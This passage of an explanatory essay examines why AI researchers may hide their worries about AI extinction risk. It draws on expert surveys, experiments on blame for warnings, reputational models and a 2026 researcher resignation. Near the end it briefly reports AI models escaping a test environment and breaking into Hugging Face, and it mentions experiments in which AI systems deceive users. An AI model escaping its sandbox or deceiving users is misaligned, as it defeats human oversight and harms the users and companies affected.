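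Grace also considers UCL's sample weaker than her own. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, roughly the share whose answers the team analysed. The team did not pay participants and sent two reminders. It acknowledges that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent the field perfectly.

The UCL data suggest one reason why researchers differ so much. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to worry most about hype. Researchers who expect AI to remain a limited tool may not mention extinction because they don't fear it.

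### The same people, both questions

In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews put versions of both questions to 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Yet when they chose the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% picked malicious use and 28.2% economic and political effects such as the concentration of power, both ahead of AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. One would expect these results if AI Impacts and UCL were both right.

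The poll is too small to be strong evidence on its own. Even if its 103 respondents had been a random sample of the field, the percentages could easily be ten points off in either direction. Cybernews also questioned them a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation had made extinction front-page news. Some answers are hard to believe. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 5.9% of the respondents, about six people, thought that AI far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields already existed.

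The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance of extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a figure. The poll is useful mainly because it includes that last group, which a median leaves out.

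*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's views before answering again. They gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk if AI development continues as usual. The study defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the panel's answers tell us little about extinction.

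After the first round of a Delphi study, each expert knows roughly what the others think, so later answers may reflect deference as well as evidence. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer alone, so their answers are a better record of private opinion, although years of listening to colleagues may have shaped those opinions too.

### Have the unworried heard the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind concern about existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. A third had never heard of the alignment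 problem or knew only the name. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

Field concludes that better explanations might change minds. But his data would look the same if concern came first, because people who worry about a subject read about it. Several respondents were safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, which strengthens the correlation between knowledge and concern in his sample. Someone may also have thought hard about machines resisting being switched off without knowing the technical terms.

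AI Impacts' results also make ignorance look less important. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of extinction that were similar to or only somewhat higher than those from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Lack of knowledge may affect whether researchers think the risk is worth discussing more than it affects the probability they give when asked.

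The same respondents to Field's survey can look worried or calm, depending on the question. Of them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated. These views can be consistent, since a person may think campaigners exaggerate a danger and still want the people building the technology to watch for it.

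### Private answers and public silence

These surveys make it hard to argue that researchers had no worries to voice. In 2016, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 47% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. That share was 68% in a similar survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient, so respondents could want more of it without fearing extinction. The 5% estimates do concern something close to extinction, and most AI researchers had published nothing about that risk under their own names.

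But many respondents had barely thought about the subject and may have settled on 5% in the few seconds after reading the question, so their answers aren't necessarily evidence of a worry they had kept to themselves. They gave the same median as everyone else, which shows that campaigners didn't skew the results, but also that people can give this number without having worried before. The case for hidden worry rests mostly on the minority of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject.

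The figures are also too low to suggest widespread secret alarm. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that another survey, by Zhang and colleagues, found a median of only 2% for a similar question. The quarter of respondents who gave 1% or less in December 2024 were probably not hiding any alarm, nor were the quarter of AAAI Fellows who told Oren Etzioni in a 2016 poll that superintelligence would never arrive.

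The results were also widely discussed, and Grace's first survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. From then on, a worried researcher could have learned that half of the colleagues who replied saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, which should have made her feel less alone. If pluralistic ignorance caused the silence, publication should have helped to end it. It may have helped less than expected, because the paper's abstract only discussed when AI would reach various abilities and didn't mention extinction.

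Events around 2023 fit reputational herding better than an information cascade. Between the 2022 survey and the one in October 2023, Bengio spoke out and hundreds of people signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the median probabilities of extinction that researchers gave privately stayed the same. If researchers had become more outspoken because they were more frightened, those figures would probably have risen. If speaking out had become less risky, people could have changed what they said without changing what they believed. Respondents were clearly taking in news about AI, since in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* the date by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

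This evidence is suggestive at best. The people who spoke out were a tiny part of the field, and their opinions could have changed completely without affecting the median. AI Impacts also drew its 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, so it wasn't surveying the same population as before.

The surveys are less useful as evidence about information cascades, because they don't show whether researchers who aren't worried used to be. The wide spread of answers counts slightly against the idea that the whole field deferred to the same few leaders, since that should have brought the answers closer together. But researchers who started from different assumptions could still give different estimates even if each had moved towards the same famous professor's opinion.

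None of these surveys compares what the same researchers say in public and in private, and apparently no published study does. Without one, nobody can tell whether the people who gave 25% in confidence had said nothing in public or were already giving interviews. AI Impacts invites researchers individually and pays them, so it could presumably ask permission to match their answers with what they have published or told reporters.

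Survey researchers can also detect opinions that people hide even in a confidential questionnaire. They show half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is likely enough to cause human extinction that I am worried". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group would agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody would know which people they were. If only 15% agreed when asked directly, about half of the worried researchers would still be hiding their worry.

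## Does fear of blame stop experts from warning?

Confidential surveys can't show whether AI researchers hold back in public, but experiments have tested whether people would warn of a disaster more readily if nobody could trace the warning to them. From ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) concluded that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect to look alarmist, and be blamed for wasted money, if nothing happens.

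### Warning with and without a name

In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks and saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people. If it never emerged, the money would be wasted.

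The warning was worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost about $100,000 per expected life saved. But 19 times out of 20, the virus would never appear and the expert would seem to have been wrong.

Half of the participants learned that their names would be public if they warned, and the other half learned that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

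Since 4 is the middle of the scale, even people who would be named leaned slightly towards warning on average. Many of them may still have leaned towards silence. If one person in six dropped from 6 to 2 when their name was attached and nobody else changed, the difference between the averages would be about the same size.

The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously. In practice, anonymous experts seldom have that assurance, because a scientist's name helps make a warning believable. The study therefore shows how much people dislike blame, but not how many real experts would choose to warn anonymously.

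### Unlikely disasters and likely ones

Caviola and colleagues expected people to be more afraid of warning about an unlikely disaster, because the warning would probably look wrong. They asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm. In one version it was 1% likely to kill 100 million people, and in the other it was 99% likely to kill one million. Either way, about a million people would die on average. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly.

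In a similar study, 498 elected local officials imagined warning the public in a newspaper article about a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Finally, 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences considered two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but only moderately severe.

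| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, milder risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 local officials | Preference for signing the article | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

All four differences are in the same direction, and with samples this large they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are also modest, between about a quarter and three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Most of the officials seem to have been fairly willing to sign.

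The two risks in each comparison differ in both severity and likelihood, so it is hard to tell which difference made people nervous. Someone who announces that 100 million people may die could fear causing a panic or sounding like a crank, however likely the deaths are. Warnings of extinction from AI also combine a low probability with an enormous loss, so the comparison is realistic even though it doesn't isolate the cause of the nervousness.

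In a repeat of the storm study, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity. Caviola (2024) tentatively suggests in *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* that a more collectivist culture may make people care more about what others think. Researchers educated in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so if Chinese AI researchers are also more reluctant to warn under their own names, public debate may underrepresent some of the most worried people in the field.

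### What the study of AI researchers can show

The study of 500 AI researchers is the most direct evidence that they expect warnings about catastrophe to bring more criticism than warnings about milder risks. But the study measured their worry about criticism, and researchers who expect criticism may still speak. The warnings were also hypothetical and covered risks ranging from job losses and the suffering of AI systems to catastrophes, so not all of the answers concern extinction.

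These studies asked people to imagine their choices, so they may understate or overstate the effect of blame. People like to think that they would be brave, and participants did not risk losing a job or a friend, so the effect may be stronger in real life. But someone who believes that their own children are in danger may care much less about blame than a volunteer imagining a storm.

Caviola and colleagues registered their plans in advance and published their data, which makes selective reporting harder. Their working paper came from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and by October 2026 it seemed to have no journal version or independent replication. The consistent results across storms, budgets and AI are reassuring, but one team designed all of the studies and used similar questions in most of them.

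### Judging a warning by what happened next

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Caviola's example is a bet on a die that pays $10 if a four comes up and costs $1 otherwise. The bet earns 83 cents on average, so taking it is sensible, even though it loses five times out of six. Calling someone foolish for taking the bet because she lost is outcome bias.

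Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justifiable when the disaster did not happen than when it did. They found the same effect in a sample of judges and lawyers, who should be unusually good at assessing conduct by what a person knew at the time. Experts are therefore right to expect some blame for a justified warning if the disaster does not happen.

It can be reasonable to think less of someone who warned of a disaster that didn't happen, because the outcome is some evidence about her judgement. Suppose an observer thinks that a warner is equally likely to be a careful expert, who says 5% when the chance really is 5%, or an alarmist, who says 5% when it is only 0.1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the observer should lower his estimate of the chance that she is careful from 50% to 49%. After 20 separate warnings without a disaster, his estimate should fall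 to 27%. If one of her first warnings came true, it should rise to about 98%.

If an expert warns once and nothing happens, her reputation should therefore hardly change, as long as people remember the probability she gave. In the earlier example of a first warner, observers heard only that she thought there was a danger, and their estimate of the chance she was able fell from 50% to 29%.

Keeping quiet carries much less risk of blame than warning. If the disaster doesn't happen, the silent expert seems to have judged well, and if it does, few people will know she saw it coming.

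### Going first

Caviola and colleagues also found that people are much more willing to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk if others have already warned. Their explanation is that a person who warns alone takes all the blame if the warning proves wrong. Scharfstein and Stein's idea of sharing the blame predicts the same result. But some participants may also have taken the earlier warnings as evidence that the danger was real.

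The finding counts somewhat against the view that experts gain reputation by raising alarm. Someone who expected a warning to bring fame would prefer to give it first. But the participants imagined a virus or a storm, not the invitations and followers that a well-known warner might gain.

The researchers then simulated a group of experts with different opinions and found that a few confident ones could set off a run of warnings. In a simple example, ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. An expert will warn only if she puts the chance at 10% or more, but each warning lowers that threshold by one percentage point. The expert at 10% warns, which lowers the threshold to 9%, so the next expert warns too, and eventually all ten have warned. If the most worried expert had put the chance at 9%, nobody would have warned.

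Experts who stay silent for fear of blame still keep their own estimates of the risk, so their silence is not an information cascade. A field can go from silence to unanimous warning without anyone in it becoming more worried. That would fit the unchanged medians in the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023.

The person who starts such a run has the highest estimate in the group, so she is also the most likely to have overestimated the danger. The others join partly because speaking has become safer. A listener who counted ten warnings might therefore conclude that the experts were very alarmed, even though their probabilities averaged 5.5%.

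### Do false alarms cost credibility?

Some worried people may keep quiet to protect their cause rather than their careers. In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, the writer recalls being asked by several people whether people working on AI safety had "cried wolf" about an earlier GPT model. The writer knew of no such case, but suspected that people who see real risks are afraid to mention them in case a false alarm makes the public ignore the next warning.

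The essay argues that this sets the standard for a warning far too high. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth accepting 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A commenter replied that the shepherd's neighbours might lose only ten times as much from a wolf as from a wasted trip up the hill. In that case, they would be right to stop coming if only one alarm in twenty were real, and nobody would help during a real attack.

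A researcher might not warn about AI because she fears that the public will stop listening to everyone who does, as the neighbours stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf. Anonymity wouldn't help her, because she isn't worried only about her own reputation. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, so the public has more reason to respond than neighbours whose own flocks were safe. But people who put the probability of catastrophe at one in a million would still think each warning wasted their time.

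Meteorologists have studied how the public responds to false alarms, because weather warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes the effect of false alarms as "still debatable". Some surveys find that people who consider a warning system inaccurate trust it less, while other researchers call the effect a myth. Yet weather services' warning thresholds make sense only if false alarms do some harm, since otherwise the services should warn of less likely storms too.

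Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which false alarms about freezing weather reduced trust and worsened participants' decisions. Giving the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. The researchers called false alarms only a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to follow warnings, so the fear of losing all credibility after one mistaken warning seems exaggerated, at least for the weather. But a warning about AI could stay unresolved for decades, and nobody knows how public trust would change in that time.

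### Scientists in other fields

Climate scientists may have understated risks for fear of seeming alarmist, according to a 2013 paper by Brysse and colleagues, who call this "erring on the side of least drama". Critch and Krueger cite this paper, as well as Taylor and Buttel, who argued in 1992 that reputation and politics can affect which problems scientists choose to study.

Scientists can make forecasts that turn out too low without fearing for their reputations. They may leave out processes that they don't understand well enough to model, or share Fermi's belief that a careful scientist plays down a small probability. To show that fear caused a low forecast, one would need evidence that the scientists privately expected something worse than they published.

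Many scientists have also warned loudly about the climate. *Climate and nature emergency* defends their public warnings against critics who question how well they communicate, and maintains that none of the warnings has been a false alarm. But a record without false alarms can also be a sign of excessive caution. If experts warned whenever they saw a 5% chance of disaster, most of their warnings would be false alarms. A group that is never wrong may be warning only when it is nearly certain, or making predictions that are too vague, or about changes too gradual, to be proved wrong.

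In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 24 of the epidemiologists surveyed (42.9%) agreed that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on whether people reported outbreaks, and 39.3% said the same of pressure not to report. Junior officials in particular might fear retaliation for drawing attention to an outbreak, or blame for failing to prevent it.

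These officials could suffer for giving a correct warning, whereas the participants in Caviola's studies feared being wrong. An AI company employee who finds a dangerous flaw is closer to the officials' position, since the flaw may embarrass the people who decide on her promotion. The survey had only about 56 respondents, who described obstacles in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many outbreaks went unreported.

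Public hostility can also silence scientists, though usually only in part. Everyone interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* knew of or assumed cases in which scientists had censored themselves. Some had abandoned a contested subject, and others had turned down particular interviews or left a social media platform. Many later returned, and some interviewees observed that the most visible scientists are those most willing to put up with abuse. If the same is true of AI, the researchers the public hears from are unusually tolerant of abuse, and their readiness to speak is a poor guide to how easy speaking is for their colleagues.

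### Making a warning less costly

An expert can lower her risk of blame by stating how unlikely she thinks the disaster is. Caviola and colleagues found that when the disaster didn't happen, people trusted a warner more and blamed her less if she had given its likelihood. An AI expert who says "I think there is a 5% chance, and that is enough to justify preparing" should therefore lose less trust and draw less blame than one who says only that AI could kill everyone, as long as reporters repeat the number.

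Objective evidence also makes it easier for experts to warn. People are more willing to warn of an asteroid that others can see for themselves, because nobody can later blame their judgement. Worries about advanced AI have mostly rested on arguments and personal estimates, but experiments in which AI systems deceive their users or escape their restrictions give worried researchers evidence they can cite.

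Caviola proposes that institutions let experts publish their estimates and evidence anonymously, with a description of their expertise and perhaps of the kind of organisation they work for. In a small field, that description could identify the expert. He also suggests regularly asking experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, so that naming a risk becomes a routine part of the job. Experts can also avoid warning alone by signing a joint letter.

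The AI Impacts surveys already do some of this, but publishing their results didn't end the silence. An anonymous estimate evidently has less influence than a colleague speaking up in a meeting.

Critch and Krueger recommended checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views to one another and to the public. Price wants scientists to avoid "epistemic slurs", his term for labels that discredit a view without answering it. In his later essay, he says people should treat it as a danger sign when they disrespect a messenger because they dislike the message. His model is a hospital where managers cannot overrule consultants on critical care, however annoying they find the consultants.

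## Did those with secure reputations speak first?

If worried experts keep quiet to protect their reputations, the first to warn should be those whom a mistaken warning would hurt least. In AI research, famous professors with permanent jobs would probably have spoken before the students and junior staff who need their references. This can be checked against the record of who spoke and when, but economists disagree about whether a strong reputation makes people bolder.

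### The price of a bold forecast

The best evidence that a secure reputation makes it safer to disagree comes from stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

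Other studies that Hirshleifer and Teoh review had similar results. Analysts with more experience and better records made bold forecasts more often, and those whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked as elite followed the consensus less closely. But these analysts may simply have had better information. The finding about job losses is more useful here because it concerns the penalty itself.

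Hirshleifer and Teoh also describe a 1995 model by Jeffrey Zwiebel, in which observers judge managers by comparing them with their peers. A fairly good manager does what everyone else does, because the comparison will then show that he is competent. An excellent manager is confident enough to try something different, and a poor one also deviates because he has little to gain from a fair comparison. In AI, the model would predict early warnings from the most eminent researchers and from people with hardly any standing in the field.

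### Why eminence can make people cautious

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, an expert recommends either a safe course, such as a standard medical treatment, or a risky one, such as a new procedure. The organisation she advises always accepts safe advice, so nobody learns anything about her ability from it. It accepts risky advice more often from experts with better reputations, and everyone then sees whether the advice was good. Her reputation therefore changes only when the organisation accepts her risky advice.

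Suppose that risky advice succeeds 80% of the time from able experts and 50% of the time from other experts. The table compares a newcomer with an established expert. Observers think the newcomer is 50% likely to be able and the established expert is 90% likely to be.

| | Newcomer | Established expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being able, before giving advice | 50% | 90% |
| After risky advice succeeds | 62% | 94% |
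| After risky advice fails | 29% | 78% |
| Chance of success needed, if only reputation matters | 65% | 77% |
| Chance of success needed, if success is also worth 100 points of reputation | 16% | 10% |

The established expert loses less from a failure than the newcomer does, which fits the stock analysts' experience. But she can gain very little from a success, because people already think highly of her. The newcomer risks 21 percentage points to gain 12, so he needs a 65% chance of success, while the expert risks 12 to gain less than 4 and needs a 77% chance.

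Lukyanov and Vlasova's result requires the balance of gains and losses from taking a risk to worsen as an expert's reputation rises. If a success revealed more about an eminent expert than about an unknown one, the eminent expert might take more risks. They expect some unknown experts to take risks to build a record and become cautious once they have one. They point out that organisations are more likely to follow an eminent expert's advice, which exposes her failures. But in their equations this doesn't affect how much evidence she needs before taking a risk, because advice that nobody follows neither helps nor harms her reputation.

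The order can reverse if experts care about more than reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova's formula allows for a bonus that the expert receives only if the risky advice succeeds. They have promotion or pay in mind, but satisfaction at having warned people of a real danger would have the same effect. If both experts value that satisfaction as much as 100 points of reputation, the established expert needs only a 10% chance of being right to speak, while the newcomer needs 16%. In this example, the established expert becomes the bolder of the two once the bonus is worth more than about six points. Secure experts should therefore speak first if they care even a little about preventing the harm.

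### Is a warning the risky option?

In this model, silence about AI resembles safe advice, because nobody finds out whether a silent researcher judged the danger well. A public warning can look foolish, so it resembles risky advice. But warnings about AI usually recommend caution, such as slower development, and if companies slow down and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the danger was real. Events will test the advice to carry on, so an eminent expert with a reputation to protect might prefer to warn.

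The answer depends on whether companies act on warnings. In the model, advice that an organisation ignores has no effect on the adviser's reputation. But a warning about AI that companies ignore stays on record and looks a little worse with each uneventful year. Companies didn't slow down in response to the warnings of the 2010s, so speaking was the risky choice then. It probably became safer in September 2026, when the heads of several leading laboratories said they supported a slower pace.

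### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, fits the prediction fairly well. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls first trying out his ideas about the risk in public in 2013, before a mostly non-technical audience at a London art gallery. In 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They cited recent advances such as self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

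Russell had openly raised the question in 1995, when the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig included a section asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. Almost twenty years passed before he began campaigning, and he had probably become more worried as the technology improved. But his choice of a lay audience for the first talk at least suggests that he was testing an argument he was not yet ready to put to his colleagues.

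Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

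Hinton said that he had changed his mind and that he had held back for a reason involving his employer. He didn't mention fearing that other scientists would think less of him. The change of mind was recent. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom, in a conversation reported by the New Yorker, that he didn't expect such machines before 2070. He also said that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, so he wasn't reluctant to sound gloomy.

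Bengio's change of mind was just as recent, and the difficulty he described was mainly personal. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. A secure reputation doesn't protect scientists from this kind of distress, and may make it worse because they have more to regret.

An expert speaking out supports the idea that reputation enforced silence only if the expert had been hiding the worry. Hinton's and Bengio's worries were mostly new, and Russell had published his question long before he campaigned about it. Bengio admitted to looking the other way, but he didn't describe hiding a fear.

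Hinton and Bengio also differed from Prendergast and Stole's jaded old-timers by reversing themselves in public. Perhaps they could do so without much risk to their reputations, since nobody would conclude from a mistaken forecast that they understood little about neural networks.

Fame also distorts the record, because newspapers report it when a Turing Award winner changes his mind but rarely when a doctoral student does. If both spoke in the same month, a historian relying on newspapers would conclude that the award winner spoke first.

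### Outsiders, young researchers and a sceptic

Famous AI researchers were not the first to warn. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, helped found the organisation that became MIRI, and he was soon writing about how to make advanced AI safe. In 2002 Bostrom, then a young philosopher, listed badly programmed superintelligence among threats to human existence. Distinguished scientists had raised the subject earlier. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue goals their makers hadn't really intended.

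Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no careers in AI research to lose, so their early warnings can fit a theory based on what people stand to lose. But early warnings from celebrities fit it too, which makes the theory easy to confirm. Early warnings from junior researchers in the field, who did have careers to lose, would be better evidence against it.

Some researchers spoke up early in their careers. Matthew Rahtz published his unease in 2017, when he was a student in Zürich. In 2016 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues, mostly early in their careers, wrote a paper that Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls influential. They discussed practical problems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can work faster that way. They acknowledged worries about extreme scenarios but argued that researchers could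 study accidents without invoking such scenarios. They may have seen this as a tactful way to introduce a disreputable subject, a good way to make progress, or both.

LeCun doesn't fit a simple version of the prediction. He shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and his reputation is about as secure as theirs, but he has consistently rejected the fear of extinction. A secure reputation should make people say what they think, whatever their view. The three men's open disagreement is some evidence that people at the top of the field speak freely. It also suggests that junior researchers may not all have been silent for the same reason, since those who agreed with LeCun had no worry to hide.

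### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, not that it was fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

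In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but express fear in private. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He thinks he was saying publicly what AI researchers already discussed among themselves.

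Some of his colleagues agreed. A New York Times report in The Irish Times quotes a group chat of Anthropic employees, in which one wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and another that "Jacob took the group chat public". Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said there had long been a "shroud" over the subject because people were afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. This evidence comes from a campaigner and one group of employees, so it doesn't show how common the fear was.

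Others soon spoke under their own names. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that Coxon was correct. He gave the estimate above 10% that made headlines, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists eight people who joined Coxon within 72 hours, six of whom still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also published testimony from employees. Such voluntary testimony shows that some insiders are worried, but can't show what their silent colleagues think.

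### Which explanation fits?

The messages from Anthropic are hard to explain with an information cascade, because these employees were still worried and had told one another so. Their openness with each other also counts against pluralistic ignorance inside the company. If the messages are representative, employees hid their worry from the public but not from their colleagues, which fits a fear of looking alarmist to outsiders.

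The order of speakers fits less well. Coxon had almost no public reputation. He had barely any online presence and wasn't prominent even among AI safety campaigners. If seniority protects people who speak out, we would not expect him to speak first. But he was leaving the industry altogether, so his standing in it mattered less to him than it would to someone who wanted another job there. How much a person expects to lose is a better guide than rank to who speaks first, although it is harder for others to observe.

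Some senior people had spoken before him. Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, had already urged "extreme caution" in a blog post and written that nobody was prepared for the speed of AI's progress. Pachocki also argued that advanced AI might be needed to defend against other AI systems, so his post was easier to reconcile with his job than Coxon's was. Staff at AI companies had also issued a joint letter in July. Hubinger's work was to reduce the danger he described, so admitting that he was worried can't have revealed much.

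Coxon may have made it less risky to speak bluntly. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all", a phrase that would have sounded far stranger from him a month earlier. The days after Coxon's resignation looked much like the series of warnings that Caviola and colleagues simulated.

Some of those who spoke may also have become more worried that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of several laboratories met afterwards to discuss what to do, and many agreed that development was moving too fast. Coxon said such incidents had increased his concern. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, which sounds as if his worry grew over time and he had not hidden it all along.

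The attention he received could have encouraged others too. Critics allege that the resignation was part of a coordinated plan to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies, and point out that groups close to effective altruism promoted his posts. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked friends and people in AI safety for advice afterwards. A coordinated plan would explain why the posts spread so fast, but not why employees had been saying the same things in private.

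### Shares and contracts

Unlike a professor, an AI company employee who speaks out can lose shares, because these companies pay staff partly in shares that they receive only after staying for a set time. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares there. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares first.

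That is a strong sign of Coxon's sincerity, but it also shows an incentive that could keep others quiet. A worried employee who stays silent until she gets her shares may look exactly like one who fears ridicule. Kirsch said his post might get him into more trouble, which sounds more like a concern about his employer than about his scientific reputation.

Contracts can have the same effect. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year because he had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the terms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want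 to raise concerns, has surveyed staff at leading developers about the obstacles they face, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

Comparing universities with companies would help to separate these motives. A professor in 2014 had no shares to wait for and no agreement forbidding criticism, so a worried professor's silence would be better evidence of concern for reputation than an employee's. An employee who stays silent until her shares vest and then speaks probably kept quiet for financial reasons. Fear of seeming alarmist would last longer, because she would still have to face colleagues and perhaps find another job.

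## Do joint letters lower the cost of speaking?

A researcher who is afraid of looking alarmist may be willing to speak if several hundred colleagues do so at the same time. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction, *Statement on AI Risk*, wrote on its page that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They hoped that a short text would make this easier and create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took such risks seriously.

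### How a letter changes the incentives

Participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments were more willing to warn of a disaster when others had already done so. With a joint letter, nobody has to go first, because the organisers can gather names privately and publish them all at once.

The signers also share any blame, though not equally. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) studied people who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They noticed that the public heard the opinions of a few famous signers, such as Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, and paid almost no attention to the rest. An unknown researcher could therefore sign without attracting much criticism.

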